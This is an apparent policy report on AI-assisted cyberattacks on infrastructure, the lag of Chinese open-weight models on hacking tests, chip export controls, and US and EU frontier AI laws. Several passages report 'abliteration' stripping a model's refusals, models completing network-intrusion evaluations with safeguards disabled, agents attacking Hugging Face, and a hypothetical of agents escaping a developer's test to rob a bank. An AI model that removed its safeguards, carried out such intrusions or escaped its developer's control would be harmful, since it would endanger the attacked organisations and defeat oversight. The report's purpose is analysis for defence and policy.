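In February 2024, the United States and its allies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, want to be paid quickly. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden by mostly using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which left little malware for security software to find.

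The American agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining access in peacetime so that it can cause disruption in a crisis. They concluded this mainly because many of the victims had little information worth spying on, and because the intruders tried to get from office networks to the control systems. The intruders stayed in the network of a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. The security company Dragos found that they had taken data on the layout of the grid and on operating procedures, the kind of knowledge the hackers in Ukraine spent months collecting.

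China denies any connection with the group, and there is no public evidence that the group has caused physical damage. Its purpose is a reasonable inference, since a utility's operating procedures are of little use to a thief. Even if the inference is correct, it doesn't mean that China intends to attack. China may want the option so that the United States hesitates during a crisis over Taiwan.

Volt Typhoon did most of this before AI agents could have helped much. Agents might now help the same staff maintain access to many more utilities or interpret the stolen diagrams. But a state that already has access doesn't need a frontier model to use it, and AI rules would not remove that access. The utilities have to do that, and many are too small to have a security team. AI may help them too, by searching their records for logins at odd hours or from unusual places.

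### How rare lasting damage is

Hackers have attacked infrastructure for decades, but they have seldom broken anything that took long to replace. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said after the French attack that attacks with physical effects remain relatively rare. Even during the 2026 war, Iranian-linked hackers had "relatively little impact" apart from a few successes, according to the security company Dataminr. Intertec Systems' *Iran-linked Shahid Kaveh Group targets UAE and GCC energy sector ICS/SCADA systems* summarises an American government advisory and reports that the group's attacks on industrial controllers caused some disruption and financial loss.

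Attackers have sometimes failed even after getting deep into a network. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers tried to sabotage more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, they damaged equipment at the farms, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. They had been inside the heating plant's network for months, but security software blocked their program for wiping its computers. The investigators suspected that a language model had written part of another wiping program, which the same attackers used on a manufacturing company. That is better evidence of AI in a sabotage campaign than anything from France, but wiping programs are not hard to write.

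| Attack | Known preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Perhaps 5 to 10 developers for six months, plus tests on centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Months |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power | About six hours; manual running for months |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Months inside the heating plant | Damaged controllers, no loss of power or heat | No outage to recover from |
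| French refrigeration, 2026 | Apparently little | Spoiled food at about 700 sites, at least 15 fires | From the same day to several days |

The table suggests that preparation increases an attack's precision more than the damage it does. The French attack seems to have taken the least work, yet it reached hundreds of sites in one night. A small attack can also do real harm to the people it reaches. According to CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions from cyber attacks, Denmark blamed a pro-Russian group for a 2024 attack on a water utility. The hackers changed the water pressure, pipes burst, and some homes lost their supply for several hours.

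The rarity of such attacks is only partly reassuring. Some attackers have probably lacked the skill to do lasting damage, and others have feared retaliation. Better AI agents could make up for the missing skill, and a war could quickly end the restraint. The attack on France came during Iran's war, although France was not the main enemy.

Attacks can also cause lasting damage. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls. The worst case for a power grid would be the loss of many large transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and a replacement can take a year or more. Spare transformers, manual switches and engineers who have practised using them would shorten a blackout regardless of who caused it or whether they used AI.

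## Chinese open-weight models and the chip controls meant to slow them

Closing an attacker's account does not stop him from using an open-weight model he has already downloaded. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In 2026 these models were a few months behind the best American models at hacking. The US government tries to keep Chinese developers behind by restricting exports of the chips they need for training.

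### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer runs the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can undo that too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to Britain's AISI.)

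Attackers may not need to alter the model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten agent tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

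Publication is also permanent. Z.ai can publish a corrected version of GLM-5.2, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

Governments still have some influence over open-weight models. Most people don't own the expensive chips that a large model needs, so they pay a hosting company to run it, and a law could require that company to watch for misuse. A government could also make developers test a model before publishing it, though only China can readily impose such a rule on DeepSeek.

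Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban would mostly affect businesses that obey it, while attackers would keep their copies. It could also hurt defenders, who can run these models without sending confidential data to anyone else. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

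### How far behind they are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. It also ran them on the 32-step office network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to finish.

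On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even at release. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the results provide little evidence about the hardest work. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

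Later tests gave quite different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2. In a test using 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the best American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

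Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. One success is weak evidence that Kimi K3 can finish the attack reliably, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in about 10% of ten-attempt tests.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, based on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests.

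Two tests by private companies in November suggested a much smaller gap. In simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The models were following multi-step instructions, so the test is probably weaker evidence of whether they could plan an attack themselves.

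Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli company A Security. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run, and the best closed model found 86%. Each test site had 14 flaws, so the difference was about one flaw per site. A Security tested no Anthropic models.

The American models' lead seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. Several models can find ordinary flaws in a website, so the best one has little room to do better. The lead is largest on tasks such as taking full control of a modern browser. Someone who wants to attack old freezer controllers doesn't need a model that can do that.

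The best closed models have also kept improving. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a new simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

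AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no staff were defending the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### What a few months mean

The difference in ability implied by the lag depends on how fast the best models are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do, measured by how long they would take a human expert, doubled about every eight months. AISI later shortened this estimate to 4.7 months.

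If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and open-weight models are 4 months behind the best closed model, the closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2 to the power of 4/4.7). If the best closed model could do a 20-hour task, an open-weight model 4 months behind could do a task of about 11 hours, and a model 7 months behind could do a task of about 7 hours.

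| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times shorter | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.4 times |
| 3 months (invented) | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times |

The table also shows why a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are catching up in ability. At the old rate of improvement, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months meant that the tasks open-weight models could complete were 1.7 to 2.4 times shorter than those the leading models could. At the faster rate, the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months means they are 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. Defenders have lost two or three months of preparation time, but attackers with open-weight models are about as far behind in ability as before.

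Newer closed models have improved faster than the 4.7-month trend, so the true ratio may be higher for now, and defenders may face a sudden jump when open-weight models catch up. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models followed it by 4 to 7 months, one could break into AISI's new network between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its July results don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest advances.

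A model that can only do tasks half as long is more than half as useful to an attacker, because he can divide a long job into pieces and connect them himself. AISI estimates that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run.

### Copying and stealing models

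Chinese developers can shorten the lag by training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it to copy Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

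On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies made a broader accusation that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. The agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, separately accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

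The Chinese government rejects such accusations. DeepSeek answered an earlier version in 2025, in a *Nature* paper about its R1 model. It said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, because such text is common on the web, but it doesn't explain thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bessent Says Trump Administration Will Scrutinize Open Source AI Models*. Such traces might show that a model was trained on text from American models, but not whether its developer obtained that text through fraud.

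Copying can't replace most of the work of building a model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small amount of good material can help a lot near the end of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to make several smaller models much better at reasoning.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so anyone training a model on Claude's answers would collect few good examples of such attacks. If so, filters on hosted models also limit what copiers can learn. But GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation, because it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found it similar to an American model four months older in cyber ability,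 and to one six months older overall.

Stealing the weights would give an attacker the whole model with no lag, including any abilities that its developer's filters normally block. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed five levels of protection for model weights:

| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make only a modest effort against each target |
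| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of research and help from national security agencies. The fourth may not be enough, because a government that considers AI decisive is likely to make stealing the best model a top priority.

One useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A thief could send that out in about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, but would need about three months at 1% of that speed, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

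### How the chip controls work

The United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing equipment, so the rule also covers chips made in Taiwan. Separate controls limit China's access to the machines it would need to make such chips itself.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes their aim as restricting China's access to technology that could modernise its military, so they are poorly suited to stopping small groups of hackers.

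The first version of the controls limited both a chip's computing power and the speed of its connection to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, which had a slower connection but still had high computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In 2023 BIS closed this gap with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

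### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers get some chips past the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Even the low estimate of 10,000 chips would fill almost five clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

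Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the original controls did little to prevent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. Kratsios made a similar allegation about Moonshot. If they are right, the controls have failed to keep the best chips from the companies that need them most, but neither claim independently confirms this.

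The US government has not enforced the controls consistently either. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Megaspeed says it obeys the law. According to Bessent, four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so.

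### Looser rules in January, tighter rules in November

In January 2026 the United States made it easier for China to buy some powerful chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but its newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

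The buyer must screen remote users, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). This limit is generous, because if American customers bought a million H200s, China and Macau could buy 500,000, more than three times the middle estimate of chips smuggled in a year.

Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. The low number of orders is weak evidence that the January policy was harmless, since China could order more later.

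On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, BIS announced a rule on rented computing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule counts linked data centres together and covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

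The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a specialist who had never seen that happen.

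The rule may work better than a ban that depends on Chinese cooperation, because it puts pressure on data centres that want to keep buying American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the 12 million limit with about 750 H100s or H200s. A Chinese company could stay below that limit by renting from several unconnected data centres, but using all the chips together would then be much harder.

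The Institute for Progress estimates that rented computing makes up a quarter of China's capacity. If the rule removed all of it, Chinese developers would be set back about five months, assuming capacity doubles every year (a rate chosen only for illustration). The real effect would be smaller, because officials will grant some licences and some companies will get around the rule.

### Why the controls affect training more

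Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, often for months. Each copy of the finished model can run on far fewer chips, and separate copies don't have to communicate. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but the finished model fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s.

The November limit also affects these uses differently. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company could repeat that training within the limit by running 750 similar chips for about five months. A training run 50 times as large would take 21 years on those chips. But the same 750 chips could run more than 90 copies of V3, far more than most hackers need.

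Access to chips can still limit an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face. If one eight-chip server could run 50 agents at a time (an invented figure), OpenAI's 1,200 agents would need 192 chips. A state could obtain that many much more easily than a small criminal group could. The controls also make it more expensive for Chinese companies to serve millions of customers or run the many experiments that lead to a better model.

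The chip controls can delay the next model but do almost nothing about the ones people have already downloaded. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, which suggests that the controls had some effect. But Chinese models' lag on cyber tasks narrowed while the controls were in force. The remaining lag does not prove that the controls are working, because nobody can observe how short it would have been without them.

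### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent made a much stronger claim about Chinese models, telling CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", according to Frudd (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports an equally sweeping claim. AsiaOne reports a weaker one, that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models.

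Attackers have used both Chinese and American models. The FBI found that most of the ARTEX installations it examined used Chinese models, and one attacker used DeepSeek against 460 targets. But GTG-1002, the French-speaking activist and a Russian espionage group all used Claude, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

Nobody knows what share of attacks involves Chinese models. American developers publish reports about misuse of their own products, which makes those cases easier to count. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has a record of it, so public cases may understate the use of Chinese models. The FBI's sample may overstate it, because ARTEX users can choose any model and may pick the cheapest.

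Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A better model can help defenders only if they can use it to find flaws first and then repair them. His department had just helped write the rule on rented chips, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger from China.

### What to do with the delay

Everyone in this dispute accepts that powerful models will probably spread, but they disagree about how much effort governments should put into slowing that down. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models is shrinking, which leaves defenders little time to prepare. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI drew the same conclusion from its tests.

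Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls quickly after the first company gets there. Keeping that ability scarce would then require governments to control more and more ordinary computers. She wants governments to concentrate on using the period before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to help society prepare.

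Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put even more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks whoever has the technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) points out that a model asked to write a marketing email has too little information to determine whether someone will use it for fraud. An email service can check the sender and the links, so it is a better place to stop the fraud. They also think restriction makes society fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep a dangerous model secret, one leak leaves many people unprepared.

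The case for restriction is that defenders need time to prepare, and some are very slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the most capable AI to materials for weapons of mass destruction and calls for tight control of chips and model weights to keep it from terrorists. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wants four bills on chips and remote access added to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

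Recent cases support the point that defenders are slow. The ECB gave banks almost four months just to submit plans for handling AI-enabled attacks, which is as long as the shortest lag AISI found. But the cases also support Toner's point that a delay helps only if people act during it, since French shops were still using old freezer controllers years after hackers began attacking similar equipment.

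An example with invented numbers shows how restriction and faster repair combine. If defenders fix 10% of their remaining serious flaws each month, 66% are left after a four-month lag. If restriction extends the lag to seven months, 48% are left. If defenders instead fix 20% a month, 41% are left after four months, so in this example doubling the speed of repair does more than adding three months of delay. Doing both leaves 21%.

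Restriction is most valuable where defenders can use the extra months, such as when customers are still testing a supplier's patch. It helps much less with equipment that will never receive another update. The owner of an old freezer controller has to replace it or disconnect it from the internet, and could do either now, whatever models China publishes next.

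## The frontier AI laws of California, Illinois, New York and the EU

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025 apply to the companies that train the most powerful models, as do parts of the European Union's AI Act. They mostly require these companies to plan for the worst risks, publish their plans and report serious accidents. No frontier AI law would require a business to replace old equipment, such as a shop's freezer controller. The laws don't depend on attackers obeying them, but they differ in which attacks a company has to plan for.

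### Whom the laws bind and what they require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers.

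California does not approve the frameworks or set a minimum safety standard. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, so a company takes less legal risk by promising less. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped independent audits from an earlier version of the bill and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns.

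New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's text before the governor signed it, requires yearly audits starting in 2028 and bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer.

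Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have the strictest duties if their models have "systemic risk". In the Act, this term covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security or society, so it is much broader than in finance. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model and the computers it runs on adequately secure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to follow the Act.

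| Law | Training threshold | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
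| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025 for new models | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's cap for one violation. Under the American laws, a developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

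### Whether SB 53 covers an attack on a bank

SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to foreseeable and material risks of very large harm. A frontier model would have to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
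- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to steal $2 billion from a bank. He picks the bank, tells the model what to look for, reads its results and decides when to move the money. On the plain wording, this theft falls outside the definition. The loss is large enough, but he hasn't made one of the listed weapons, the model has stayed under its user's control, and the cyberattack clause doesn't apply because a person supervised the attack. Supervision wouldn't matter if he had used the model's expert-level help to make a nuclear weapon, because the weapons clause doesn't mention supervision.

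The law does not define "meaningful", so some cases are hard to place:

| How the $2 billion theft happens | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A person carries out the attack, following the model's advice | No |
| An agent does most of the work, but a person approves each main step | Probably not |
| A person names the bank and leaves the agents unsupervised | Probably |
| Agents escape from a developer's test and rob the bank | Yes |

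The GTG-1002 spying campaign resembles the second row, because its operators left most of the work to Claude but made the important decisions. The bank loses the same amount in every row, but the law is less likely to cover the attack when the criminal supervises his agents more closely.

The gap matters less in practice than it seems. Breaking into a bank is a crime regardless of SB 53, whose definition mainly determines what a developer has to plan for and report. A developer can't know how closely customers will supervise their agents, so if its model could rob a bank unsupervised, it has to plan for that. The monitoring and account bans it uses to prevent unsupervised robberies would also hinder supervised ones. But if a model can greatly help an attacker and still can't finish an attack alone, its developer could legally leave bank attacks out of its framework.

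The $1 billion test is also a poor fit for a financial crisis. The law doesn't count a fall in the value of shares. The shortfall that New York Fed economists estimated was made up of payments that had not arrived, and most of that money would be late rather than lost. Even an attack by unsupervised agents that started a bank run might therefore not cause $1 billion in damage. The Binance theft was easily large enough, but people directed it.

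Another exclusion, which works rather like a test of uplift, covers risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". The Livermore physicists of the 1960s worked from public facts, but their finished design was not publicly available. The exclusion would probably not apply to a model that produced such a design, but it would apply to one that summarised a physics textbook.

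Under California's SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights and keep them for later, and the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. The EU's code calls for companies to report such a theft within five days.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word, so their laws have the same gaps. The EU's code is broader on cyberattacks because it lists the risk that a model enables large-scale attacks. A company that follows the code has to consider attacks by criminals whether or not they supervise their AI agents.

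### Foreign developers who sell into the market

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Chinese company that meets the thresholds and sells access to New Yorkers has the same duties as a New York company. Large developers must also file a statement with the state naming their owners and a contact. The EU Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and generally requires them to appoint a representative there.

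The thresholds may exclude some of the foreign models that attackers use. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Later Chinese models probably used more computation, but an efficient developer could stay below the American threshold for some time. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as covered if the model is capable enough.

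California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

Government laboratories are even harder to bring under these laws. New York and Illinois define the "person" who develops a model as an individual, a company or another non-governmental body, so neither law covers a model that a foreign army trains for itself. Even if the laws did cover it, no American state could make a foreign army file a transparency report.

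Where a law applies, its effect depends on what the developer could lose by breaking it. Alibaba has customers and contracts abroad that it would not want to risk. A company that releases its model weights for free and has no office in the United States could ignore a fine from New York. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. This works for a hosted model but not for published weights.

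### Duties on developers, users and targets

Laws can also put duties on people who use AI and on the organisations that attackers are likely to target. These duties fail for different reasons when the attacker ignores the law.

Duties on developers still work against an attacker who ignores the law, but only until he switches to an open-weight model or to a developer the law doesn't cover. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their safeguards and follow them, but lets them choose which safeguards to use. It doesn't require them to monitor customers or close accounts.

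Duties on users are the least effective against a hostile state. Unauthorised access to a computer is already a crime in most countries, and American prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer and Russian military officers over cyberattacks, but none of them has stood trial in the United States. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have raised the penalties for AI-assisted fraud, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Higher penalties might deter fraudsters in the United States but would do little to deter those in North Korea.

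Duties on honest users are more useful. The thieves who robbed Binance misused the company's own AI tool. A rule that made companies restrict what such tools can do would bind Binance, so it could work even if the thieves ignored the law. The three states' frontier laws contain no such rule.

Requiring likely targets to secure their systems works against the widest range of attackers, because a repaired flaw stops someone whether they use Claude, DeepSeek or no AI. The European Central Bank's demand that banks produce action plans is one example. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health to manage their cyber risks and give early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Many of the small French shops whose freezers overheated would be below its size threshold. The United States has mandatory security standards for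 the large power grids but much weaker ones for water. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check waterworks' cyber security during routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction a few months later after three states and industry groups sued.

Legal duties on potential targets of attacks fail when the targets can't afford to comply or nobody checks whether they do. A legal requirement doesn't give a small utility the money to hire a security team, so the government may have to pay for the work or do it itself.

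An example with invented numbers shows why a government might want to place duties on both AI developers and the targets of attacks. Suppose that 100 groups attack in a year. Sixty use a hosted model from a developer that the law covers, 25 use open-weight models and 15 use no AI. If the developers' safeguards stop half of the 60, they stop 30 groups. If better security at the targets stops half of all attacks, it stops 50. Together the two measures stop 65, which is the 30 plus half of the remaining 70. Target duties stop more attacks in this example because they work against all the groups, but they require thousands of organisations to act, while developer duties require only a handful.

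### The argument that only the law-abiding comply

Some critics object that AI regulation restrains only those who obey it, an argument people also make against gun control. In March 2023, when several thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the investor Bill Ackman said a pause would give "the bad guys six more months to catch up". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote later that year, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance in it and the West does not.

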